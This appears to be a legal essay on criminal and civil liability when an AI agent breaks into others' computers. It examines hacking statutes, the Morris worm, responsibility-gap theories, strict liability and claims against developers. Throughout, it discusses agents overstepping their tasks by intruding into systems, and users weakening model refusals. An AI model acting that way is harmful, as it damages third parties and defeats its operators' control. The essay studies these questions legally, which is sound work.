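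Section 1 of England's Criminal Damage Act 1971, the statute in *R v G*, makes it an offence to damage another person's property recklessly. If the agent sent commands that ruined the firm's machinery, a prosecutor could charge the warned operator without proving intent to enter the firm's computers. But under section 10(5), changes to a computer's contents do not count as damage to the computer unless they impair its physical condition. If the agent only deleted or corrupted data, the prosecutor would have to use computer crime law.

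### The computer crime statutes

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), at section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. Section 1030(a)(5) creates three offences of damaging a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. The nearest English equivalent is section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

| Offence | State of mind about the act or access | State of mind about the harm | Maximum prison term for a first offence |
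|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intends to cause damage | 10 years |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses the computer without authorisation | Reckless about damage | 5 years |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses the computer without authorisation | None required, but there must be both damage and loss | 1 year |
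| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Knows that the act is unauthorised | Intends to impair a computer, program or data, or is reckless about it | 10 years |

The two longer American terms apply only if the offence caused one of several listed harms. One is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and the firm lost far more than that.

Paragraph (A) does not mention access. An operator who starts an agent arguably causes it to transmit commands, and knows that it will. But the paragraph applies only if the operator also intended to do damage, and intending to gain access is not enough.

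Paragraph (B) requires the defendant to *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. Paragraph (C) requires no fault for the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Neither paragraph therefore covers someone who recklessly deploys an agent that then breaks into a computer.

If the agent chose the target on its own, the operator can argue that they never intended to access the firm's system. The US Justice Department's policy makes this defense harder for prosecutors to rebut. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the policy expects federal prosecutors to show that defendants knew, when they acted, the facts that made their access unauthorized. An operator who did not know that the agent had found the firm could hardly have known that the firm had not given it permission.

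The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that a prosecutor could use paragraph (B) by arguing that someone who deliberately disables a highly capable model's safeguards and runs it to exploit software flaws recklessly disregards a known risk. The hobbyist also removed safeguards, so this argument seems to help show recklessness about damage, but it doesn't prove that the access was intentional. It would be stronger against someone who asked the agent to exploit flaws than against someone who asked it to find cheap flights. Ballard Spahr also notes that no court has addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

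Courts have begun to address who commits the offence. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled by early August 2026 that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law but that its user might. A deliberate operator therefore cannot treat the agent as the culprit. Section 2(b) of title 18 has a similar effect, since it treats anyone who wilfully causes another to perform a criminal act as having performed it themselves. Complicity law does little to extend liability beyond this operator. Under English law, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains, an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and an operator who set a lawful task had no such intent.

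The warned operator's position depends on who gave the warning and what it was about. An operator who sees an agent probe one server knows that it may enter others, but awareness of a risk is not intent. A warning from the system's owner can make further access unauthorised. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a civil case about a company that gathered users' data from Facebook with the users' permission, the Ninth Circuit held that the company's continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised, as Mondaq recounts. If the firm had told the hobbyist to keep the agent out, and the hobbyist sent it back, a prosecutor would have a good case. If the hobbyist merely left the agent running and it returned without being told to, the case would be weaker, though a jury might infer that the hobbyist was content for it to return.

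The result also affects the firm's claim for compensation. Section 1030(g) lets a victim sue for losses from a violation of the Act, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage and income lost while systems were down. The firm would not need to prove a duty of care, so it could avoid the negligence rule against recovering purely financial loss. But it would have to prove intentional access, as a prosecutor would, though only on the balance of probabilities.

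Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act comes closer to covering reckless operators. Recklessness about impairing a computer is enough, and under section 3(4) it need not relate to any particular computer, program or data. An English defendant therefore cannot defeat this part of the offence by arguing that the agent chose the victim. Under section 3(5), doing an act includes causing an act to be done, so a defendant who acts through an agent can still be liable.

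But the defendant must still know, at the time, that the act is unauthorised. If "the act" means the agent's login to the firm's server, an operator who was asleep did not know about it. A prosecutor would argue for reading "the act" more broadly, as causing a series of intrusions, at least some of which the operator knew from the test run would be unauthorised. Knowing that an agent *might* do something unauthorised is still less than knowing that it will. The warned operator is therefore at greater risk of conviction in England than in the United States, but a conviction would be far from certain. The oblivious operator is not liable for these offences in either country.

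### The Morris worm

The best-known American case about a program that spread further than its author expected is *United States v. Morris* (1991). On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet. He wanted to show that network security was weak, and he released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide its origin. The worm could get into a computer through a flaw in the email program, through a flaw in a program that gave out information about users, through a feature that let trusted machines connect without a password, or by guessing passwords.

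Morris did not want the worm to slow anything down, so he programmed it to check whether each computer already had a copy before copying itself. Administrators could have blocked it by programming their machines to falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one in every seven times a machine reported having one. He badly underestimated how often machines would be checked. Copies piled up until computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

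A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of the CFAA, which punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss. On appeal, Morris argued that the government also had to prove that he intended the loss. The Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, and Morris had meant his program to enter other people's machines. His sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine stood. Paragraph (C) of the current Act also requires intent only for the access.

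Under *Morris*, the fact that software selected the victim is no defence by itself if its author meant it to enter computers without permission. Morris did not choose the computers his worm entered and could not have listed them. An operator who told an agent to break into any shop with weak security would be in the same position, even if they had never heard of the shop it picked.

The case does not support much more than that. Morris planned his entry, and only the amount of damage was unintended, whereas the hobbyist did not intend the entry itself. The court quoted a 1986 Senate report, which said Congress had chosen the word "intentional" to focus on people who show "a clear intent to enter, without proper authorization". That description fits Morris, but not someone whose agent went into a supplier's server while looking for an invoice.

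Instructions such as "do whatever it takes to get the data" fall between these cases. A jury could treat those words as permission to break in, particularly if the operator knew that the data was behind a login, or as something people say to software without meaning much by it. Its decision would probably depend on the surrounding messages.

### Drivers who relied on automation

Prosecutors have more experience with automated cars than with AI agents. The closest examples are two American cases in which they charged people in partly or fully automated cars over harm that happened while the car was in control.

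Kevin Aziz Riad was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision, when his car left a freeway in Gardena, California, in December 2019. It ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, but the car's data showed no braking in the six minutes before the crash. Prosecutors charged Riad, as the driver, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and the charging documents did not mention Autopilot. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge gave him two years' probation.

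In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Police said that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone, while her lawyers maintained that she was only listening to it. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

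Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, so Vasquez admitted a more blameworthy state of mind than the original charge required, although for a less serious crime. Both cases also support the claim that prosecutors will pursue the nearest human even when a company designed the system that failed.

The two cases are limited guides to what would happen to an agent's operator. Both ended in pleas, so no appeal court ruled on how responsibility divides between a person and an automated system. Both also involved a death and a defendant in a driver's seat, where the law had long required constant attention and made it an offence not to give it. A prosecutor who charged an operator over a corrupted database would have no death and no comparable duty or offence to rely on. Nobody needs a licence to run an agent or has to watch it continuously, and people often use agents so that they can leave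 them unattended.

### The debate over prosecution in autumn 2026

The question became urgent in Washington after several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, beginning with OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face in July. Most of the public argument has been about companies, and only part of it applies to individuals.

Michael Zweiback, a former head of the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). If an agent escaped and caused substantial damage, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "if anyone associated with AI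 violates criminal law, we'll investigate that". Blanche's "anyone" plainly includes private operators, but his statement applies only where someone has violated criminal law, and whether reckless deployment does so is disputed. The White House has also ordered prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to access computers illegally.

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, is doubtful. The CFAA repeatedly uses the words "knowingly" and "intentionally", and nothing suggests that the companies directed their agents to enter anyone's network. Even if an agent acts intentionally in some sense, Raj expects that to be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. The statute's text supports Raj and Bailey. Even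 under paragraph (B), which Zweiback may have had in mind, a prosecutor would need evidence that someone intended the access.

The best reply comes from Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, who argues, in Johnson's account, that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. After a second, third or fourth incident, the next one is "at a minimum knowing". That seems too strong for a hobbyist. A hobbyist who has read about incidents with other people's agents knows that a risk exists, which could establish recklessness, but being aware of a 5% chance of harm falls far short of knowledge. The argument is stronger if the earlier incidents involved the hobbyist's own agent.

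Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that reports on the Hugging Face intrusion would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) similarly contrasts a human who knowingly exploits a flaw, which is certainly a crime, with an agent that does so. Ohm accepts that criminal law has a place, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his warning that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws. He put more emphasis on civil claims, consumer protection law and new strict liability for developers.

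Ohm's substitution works less well for an individual. American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work, even when senior managers knew nothing about it, but it has no such general rule for private people. If the hobbyist had hired a human assistant who broke into the firm's computers on their own initiative, the assistant would be guilty and the hobbyist probably would not. If an AI agent did the same thing, there may be nobody to convict. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, also worries that current law might hold nobody liable if an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

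FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would focus on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and that it could not punish someone who had "created something lawfully" if "a criminal took it and changed it" and then spread it. Tucker's report treats this as a sign of narrow enforcement. The remark is reassuring for people who publish open-weight models in good faith, but it implies greater risk for people who modify them, because Patel put the blame on whoever made the change.

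But Patel was describing a modifier who is already a criminal. The hobbyist changed the model without meaning to commit any crime, and so fits neither the innocent creator nor the criminal in Patel's example. Patel's remark was also about how the FBI would spend its resources, and it has no legal force. As of 24 September, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation into the autonomous attacks.

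### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Congress could remove much of the difficulty by changing the state of mind the CFAA requires. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would hold both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as already introduced, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports only plans to introduce it.

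Accounts of the rule for operators differ in a way that would matter in court. Just before the announcement, Roll Call described a plan to make users liable for reckless deployment and AI firms liable for reckless design. A more detailed Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes an amendment to the CFAA under which operators face criminal and civil liability if they *know* that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. The amendment would also give the US attorney general and state attorneys general general power to prosecute.

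Under a rule against reckless deployment, a prosecutor would no longer need to prove that the warned operator meant to enter the firm's system. Awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk would be enough, and the test run would be strong evidence of it. Under the second description, the same operator might escape liability. If knowing that the agent *will* cause damage means being practically certain of it, having seen one probe is not enough. A court could instead take the words to mean knowing that the agent behaves with disregard for the consequences, and then the test run might be enough. That reading is problematic because recklessness is a state of mind, and the law does not recognise an agent as having one.

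An oblivious operator would escape liability under either version. 葉 describes a stricter rule for developers, who would be liable if they failed to provide reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or *should have known*, that their agent was capable of it. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, and 葉 reports that developers would face both criminal and civil liability.

This could produce an odd result for people who build their own agents. Someone who installs a finished agent and never thinks about the risk would be an operator and therefore innocent. But the hobbyist retrained a model and built the agent around it, which a prosecutor could try to treat as development. Under a broad enough definition of "developer", the hobbyist could be guilty without ever having thought about the firm's computers, because someone who deliberately weakens a model's refusals should know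 what it might do.

For users, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* instead proposes an intent-based offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails. This would avoid the problem of intentional access, because the guilty act would be the user's own and would come before the agent chose any target. The offence would also be much easier to prove against the hobbyist, who could not deny having meant to weaken the refusals. But people also retrain models to refuse less for harmless reasons, such as security research or fiction, and the offence would cover them too unless it also required risk or harm.

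## The view that fault rules leave a gap

Suppose the hobbyist had spent the $2,000 on precautions, leaving a 1% chance of the break-in. If it still happened, a court applying negligence law would probably find that the hobbyist had taken reasonable care and award the firm nothing. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts this result for England, where a loss that is nobody's fault stays with whoever suffered it.

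Critics of fault rules object that the firm did nothing to create the risk. They add that criminal law leaves a similar gap when no human involved had the required state of mind. Strict civil liability would make the hobbyist pay in such cases, and strict criminal liability would let a court punish the hobbyist. But a good argument for making a careful person pay does not by itself justify punishing them.

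### Matthias and the responsibility gap

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for the results of normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something the manual doesn't describe. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

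A machine that keeps learning doesn't fit this division, because nobody can specify in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since delivery. The failure wasn't necessarily a programming mistake either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that it is unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control. He also thinks that society can't realistically give up such machines, so it must find another way to deal with the harm.

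This argument applies poorly to the hobbyist. Matthias gives planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis as examples of tasks that need these machines, whereas the hobbyist could have left the agent off. The hobbyist also controlled the decisions that made the agent dangerous. Matthias allows for this kind of responsibility in a footnote, where he writes that the elevator's maker might still be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings. In a later interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

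*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example closer to present-day agents. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user can argue that the request was general and lawful, and that the copying was too remote from the request. California's section 1714.46 bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but leaves room for arguments about foreseeability.

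In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener denies that there is a moral gap. He argues that people are answerable for harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they met that obligation. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation. With AI, so many people meet both conditions that the problem is too much responsibility. On this view, the MJ Rathbun operator owed Scott Shambaugh an explanation of what had happened, whether or not a court would have found the operator careless. But an explanation wouldn't pay to repair the firm's computers, and Kiener accepts that someone who took due care can still avoid blame and legal liability.

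### Krook's 20 outcomes

Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp applies the idea of a gap to criminal law in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. In his scenarios, AI agents hire people through online platforms to do physical jobs, and these "taskers" may not know what they are helping with. Krook asks whether each of four parties would be criminally liable in each of the five scenarios.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Tasker |
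|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to make lots of money, an agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| A user gets round an agent's safeguards to plan a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give the agent instructions | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
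| A user starts a team of agents that instruct one another | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts 1 outcome where a party is clearly liable, 10 where liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and 9 where the party is not liable. These totals are correct if "unlikely" counts as conditional and "very unlikely" as not liable.

The figure of 9 counts negative outcomes for individual parties, not crimes for which nobody is liable. Five of the nine are for the agent itself, which no court could convict in any scenario. Only four of the 15 outcomes for humans are negative. A better measure of the gap is the number of scenarios in which every human might escape conviction, which is four out of five. In the pyramid scheme, for example, this would happen if none of the taskers knew what they had joined.

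This count can show that a gap is possible and where it might arise, but not how common it is. Krook chose the scenarios, and adding five more with deliberate criminals would make the gap look much smaller. The count also leaves out civil claims and classes the pyramid-scheme user as innocent because they intended no crime, although recklessness is enough for some offences.

Krook considers two other solutions and mostly rejects them. Requiring a human to approve every decision would make agents very slow, and punishing the agent would achieve little because its user could start another copy. Krook instead proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, alongside the offence of knowingly bypassing guardrails. Krook thinks that offence would also make safety rules for developers more effective, since users would have to leave the safeguards in place.

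The bypassing offence requires intent, so it isn't strict liability. Strict liability for commonly known risks would go much further, because it could cover a break-in by an unmodified agent whose operator had taken every sensible precaution. Krook presents this as a reform of criminal law, but the main model, England's Animals Act 1971, imposes civil liability to pay compensation rather than criminal liability.

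### Animals, dynamite and employees

Civil law already imposes liability without fault in a few situations. These are the tests for the ones people most often compare with AI agents.

| Who is liable | Test in the United States | Test in England |
|---|---|---|
| Keepers of wild animals | People have not generally domesticated the category of animal, and it is likely to injure someone unless restrained | People in the British Isles do not commonly domesticate the species, and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they cause is likely to be severe |
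| Keepers of other dangerous animals, such as a dog that bites | The owner knew or had reason to know that the animal was unusually dangerous for its category, and this tendency caused the harm | The damage was likely, or likely to be severe, because of characteristics that are unusual for the species or appear only in particular circumstances, and the keeper knew of them |
| People who carry on abnormally dangerous activities | The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common use | No general rule, although *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) covers exceptionally dangerous things that escape from land |
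| Employers | An employee commits a civil wrong within the scope of employment | An employee, or someone in a similar position, commits a civil wrong closely connected with the job |

Krook would treat the user as the agent's keeper and ask whether the user knew it was dangerous. An agent might be dangerous because it has known criminal features, lacks safeguards, or uses an open-source model that has not gone through proper adversarial testing. This mixes two of the rules in the table. Under the Animals Act, the keeper of a tiger is liable without proof that they knew tigers were dangerous, and knowledge matters only for species not classed as dangerous.

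The rule for dogs fits the warned operator, who had watched the agent probe a stranger's server. That operator would be liable for a later break-in even after adding sensible precautions, as the owner of a dog with a history of biting can be. The oblivious operator would not be liable under the English test, but under the American test the firm could argue that anyone who weakens a model's refusals has reason to know that it may behave unusually badly.

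To make careful operators pay as well, a court or legislature would have to impose liability without fault for unattended agents, as the law does for tigers. The old rule on livestock may be a better match. In England and many American states, people whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land must pay for the damage, however careful they were. Cattle aren't especially dangerous, but they are known to wander. However, the American animal rules cover only physical harm, so a firm that had lost only money would face the same obstacle as in negligence.

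The rule on abnormally dangerous activities is also a difficult fit. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, think most courts are unlikely to extend it to agents unless a major event pushes them to. In the hobbyist case, reasonable care leaves a 1% chance of damage to one firm's computers, and a court would be unlikely to compare that risk with blasting in a city. They wrote in November 2024 that deploying agents was clearly not a common activity. Two years later, people run agents at home with free software, so to argue that the activity is uncommon, the firm would have to describe it more narrowly, as leaving an agent with weakened refusals unattended.

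An older American version of the test, which many courts still use, has six factors, including the activity's value to the community. Weil and colleagues expect this factor to count against strict liability, because defendants can point to possible cures for diseases and faster economic growth. A hobbyist whose agent was searching for cheap flights would find that argument harder to make.

The most natural comparison seems to be with an employee. If the hobbyist had employed a person who damaged the firm's computers while doing the job, the hobbyist would usually have to pay, even without being at fault. But an employer's liability depends on the employee's, and Weil and colleagues note that no court has ever held software liable for a civil wrong. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has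 the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports a similar conclusion for England, where nobody is vicariously liable for an AI's own acts.

A legislature could get round this without making agents legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang explain that Roman law did something comparable for slaves, who had no legal personality. A master was fully liable for business that a slave did on the master's orders. For other business that the slave did using a fund they managed, the master was liable only up to the fund's value.

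The limits on an employer's liability would still produce odd results, because they would protect operators from paying for some of the worst failures of control. If the agent broke into the firm's system while looking for the hobbyist's invoice, Weil and colleagues think this would probably count as part of the job, since the agent was pursuing the hobbyist's goal by bad means. If it abandoned the invoice and broke in to mine cryptocurrency for itself, the hobbyist would probably escape liability.

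### Weil's case for strict civil liability

Gabriel Weil thinks the law should make AI developers pay for harm even where existing doctrine doesn't. *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that people injured by a neighbour's blasting or pet tiger can expect compensation even if the neighbour took reasonable precautions, and argues for treating frontier AI development much the same way. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* says courts could classify training and deploying unpredictable and uncontrollable systems as abnormally dangerous, or state legislatures could tell courts to apply strict liability. Weil is mainly concerned with companies at the frontier, so applying the argument to hobbyists needs further argument.

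The point from Weil and colleagues that transfers best is that, in negligence cases, courts ask how carefully someone drove, but not whether taking an SUV on that trip was worth the risk. They expect courts to be equally reluctant to find it unreasonable to use an agent for a particular task. Herbosch is more optimistic that courts will examine that decision.

Negligence and strict liability can give a careful operator different incentives. Suppose running an agent is worth $3,000 to someone who has spent $2,000 on precautions. Under negligence law, the operator gains $1,000 and has no legal reason to stop. But the remaining 1% chance of a $200,000 loss costs other people $2,000 on average, so running the agent does more harm than good. Strict liability would add that $2,000 to the operator's expected costs, and an operator with enough money to pay damages would not run the agent.

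Strict liability also makes causation easier to prove. Weil and colleagues warn that claimants may struggle to identify a precaution that would have prevented their injury, because preventing agents from misbehaving is still largely an unsolved technical problem. If precautions in the hobbyist case cut the risk only from 5% to 3%, the firm loses in negligence because they would probably not have prevented the break-in. Under strict liability, the firm would only have to show that the agent caused the damage, and it could recover the full $200,000.

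### "Risky agents without intentions"

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that people could avoid rules that depend on intention by acting through software, which has no intentions in the human sense. They would apply objective standards, which depend on how a reasonable person would behave rather than on what the defendant was thinking. The law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule normally requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose, it could instead require the people who design, maintain and use the program to act reasonably. In general, they think nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI.

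Ayres and Balkin argue that the law takes people's state of mind into account mainly to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that someone accused of making online threats was at least reckless about how others would understand them. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of prosecution. An AI program has no freedom to protect, and the threat of punishment doesn't stop it speaking. But its operator, who would have to pay, may well be deterred. Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that the humans are the real parties, so their argument doesn't fully answer this concern.

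Ayres and Balkin think users should take reasonable steps to check AI-generated claims before publishing them. In defamation claims by public figures, such a duty would remove the advantage operators now gain by not reading their agents' posts. In Ayres and Balkin's example, a person decides what to publish. For the MJ Rathbun operator, the equivalent failure would be giving the agent a blog without reviewing its posts.

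Most of this amounts to negligence, so it would not help a firm harmed by a careful operator. Applying it unchanged in criminal law would also be dangerous. If prosecutors could use the same standard under the hacking statutes, the oblivious operator could go to prison for acting unreasonably. Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law as an area where intention matters, but they analyze only defamation and copyright in detail.

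Other scholars have proposed ways to keep fault but make it easier to prove. Mukherjee and Chang would use an agent's observable behaviour and design as evidence about the people behind it. Its goals would indicate their intent, its predictions their foresight and its safety features their care. The weakened refusals in the hobbyist's agent would then count as evidence of poor care. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) sets out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. Even if a court treated the break-in as intentional, it would still need a reason to attribute that intention to the hobbyist.

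### Objections to liability without fault

Many people think it is unjust to punish someone who did nothing wrong. This objection is fairly weak against strict civil liability, because damages are not a punishment. After the break-in, somebody has to bear the $200,000 loss, and the hobbyist chose to take the risk while the firm did not. The result can still be harsh, since a careful hobbyist could lose their entire savings.

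The objection is much stronger against strict criminal liability. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face intrusion in 2026, proposes that anyone who deploys an AI should be liable as if they had taken its actions themselves. This would include criminal liability and would apply to private individuals running models at home. If an offence required intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. One commenter replied that dog owners should pay when their dog bites someone, but that it would be "frankly deranged" to treat them as if they had intentionally bitten the victim. Another pointed out that companies would face fines while individuals could face prison. The post's author agreed that the law should be more lenient with individuals, which gives up much of the proposal for hobbyists.

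Courts have also resisted convicting people of serious offences without fault. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), the House of Lords quashed the conviction of Stephanie Sweet, a teacher whose tenants had smoked cannabis in a farmhouse that she let out and seldom visited. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew this, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. A person who downloads a model without knowing that someone else has retrained it to refuse less could rely on similar reasoning, but the hobbyist who retrained it could not. Where prosecutors need not prove fault, a modest fine for running certain agents without required safeguards would be easier to justify than a conviction for hacking.

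Another objection is that people would give up harmless projects. Someone whose agent sorts photographs has little to fear from strict civil liability, since they pay nothing unless the agent causes harm, but they may not know how small the risk is. Hobbyists also don't receive all the benefits of their projects. If someone's agent fixes bugs in free software, other people get most of the benefit, but that person would have to pay for any harm it caused. This objection is a good reason to limit strict liability to agents that pose unusual risks.

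Strict liability could make some hobbyists test more carefully. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* observes that negligence rules can discourage companies from looking for risks, because a claimant may later use the findings against them. If operators have to pay for harm regardless of what they knew, a worrying test result doesn't weaken their position in a civil case. This is true of a rule like the one for tigers, but a rule like the one for dogs would discourage testing, because operators would be strictly liable only if they knew of the danger.

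The most difficult practical problem is deciding which agents are dangerous enough. A legislature can list dangerous animals by species, as Britain does in the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, which requires keepers to have a licence and insurance. But an agent's dangerousness depends on its model, instructions and permissions, and its operator can change all of these in minutes. The MJ Rathbun agent switched between several companies' models while it was running. A statute could cover agents that have weakened refusals, can log in to other people's systems, and act without approval. Operators could check for those features before starting an agent, but the definition would have excluded the gym-booking agent in Australia, which nobody had retrained. Without the requirement of weakened refusals, the statute would cover that agent, but also a great many ordinary assistants that never harm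 anyone.

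## The view that responsibility belongs with upstream developers

Even if the hobbyist is strictly liable, the firm can collect at most $20,000 of its $200,000 loss. Supporters of upstream liability would therefore let the firm sue whoever made the model or the agent software. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) describes the aim as shifting risk from society to "the companies seeking vast revenues".

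The argument also rests on developers' ability to prevent harm. They choose the training data, test the model before release and hear about failures from many users, whereas the hobbyist sees one agent. They can also make a single change that protects everyone. Suppose 10,000 people run agents like the hobbyist's, each with a 5% chance of causing $200,000 of damage. If the developer could cut that chance to 4% by leaving some hacking material out of the training data, it would prevent $20 million of expected harm. A hobbyist who made the same improvement to one agent would prevent only $2,000, which would not pay for the research. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party who can prevent harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", and argued that this party should usually bear the loss.

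Upstream liability might also work where the operator is a criminal undeterred by the threat of a lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, told US senators that existing law "will under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI".

The hobbyist can still be liable under this view, because a court can hold several people liable for the same loss. A developer that pays the firm might then claim a share back from the hobbyist, though that claim may be worth little.

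### Defective designs, missing warnings and foreseeable misuse

The firm could sue the developer in ordinary negligence, but product liability law is designed for claims against makers. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law lists three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a corrupted copy of a model. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect if the same is true of reasonable instructions or warnings.

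These rules apply to businesses that sell or distribute products, and American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued the company behind a chatbot app. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that a federal court let the product claim go ahead because it concerned the app's design and not the ideas the app expressed. The court also let her pursue Google, which had allegedly supplied the underlying model as a component. This second ruling supports holding upstream developers responsible, because a model inside a home-made agent is also a component. But the parties settled, so the case produced no finding of liability.

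To prove a design defect, the firm would need a specific alternative design. If it sued the agent software's author, it could propose a default setting that asks for approval before each new login, but the author would reply that the hobbyist could have switched it off. If it sued the model's developer, it could propose training data with less material on breaking into computers. Retraining a model to refuse less does not by itself teach it a skill it never learned, so this design might have helped even after the hobbyist's changes. The developer could answer that the same material helps people find and repair security flaws. It would also argue that withholding the model is not an alternative design, and courts are usually reluctant to condemn a whole type of product.

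The warning claim looks weaker because the hobbyist knew that the refusals were a safeguard and deliberately weakened them, but the firm can cite *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) in support. Luis Liriano, aged 17, lost his right hand in a supermarket's meat grinder after someone had removed its safety guard. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard, even where the removal defeats a design claim. Hobart, the manufacturer, knew that many buyers were removing the guards. The jury nevertheless put 95% of the blame shared by the two companies on the supermarket and 5% on Hobart. A warning about retraining might also have made no difference to the hobbyist, in which case its absence did not cause the break-in.

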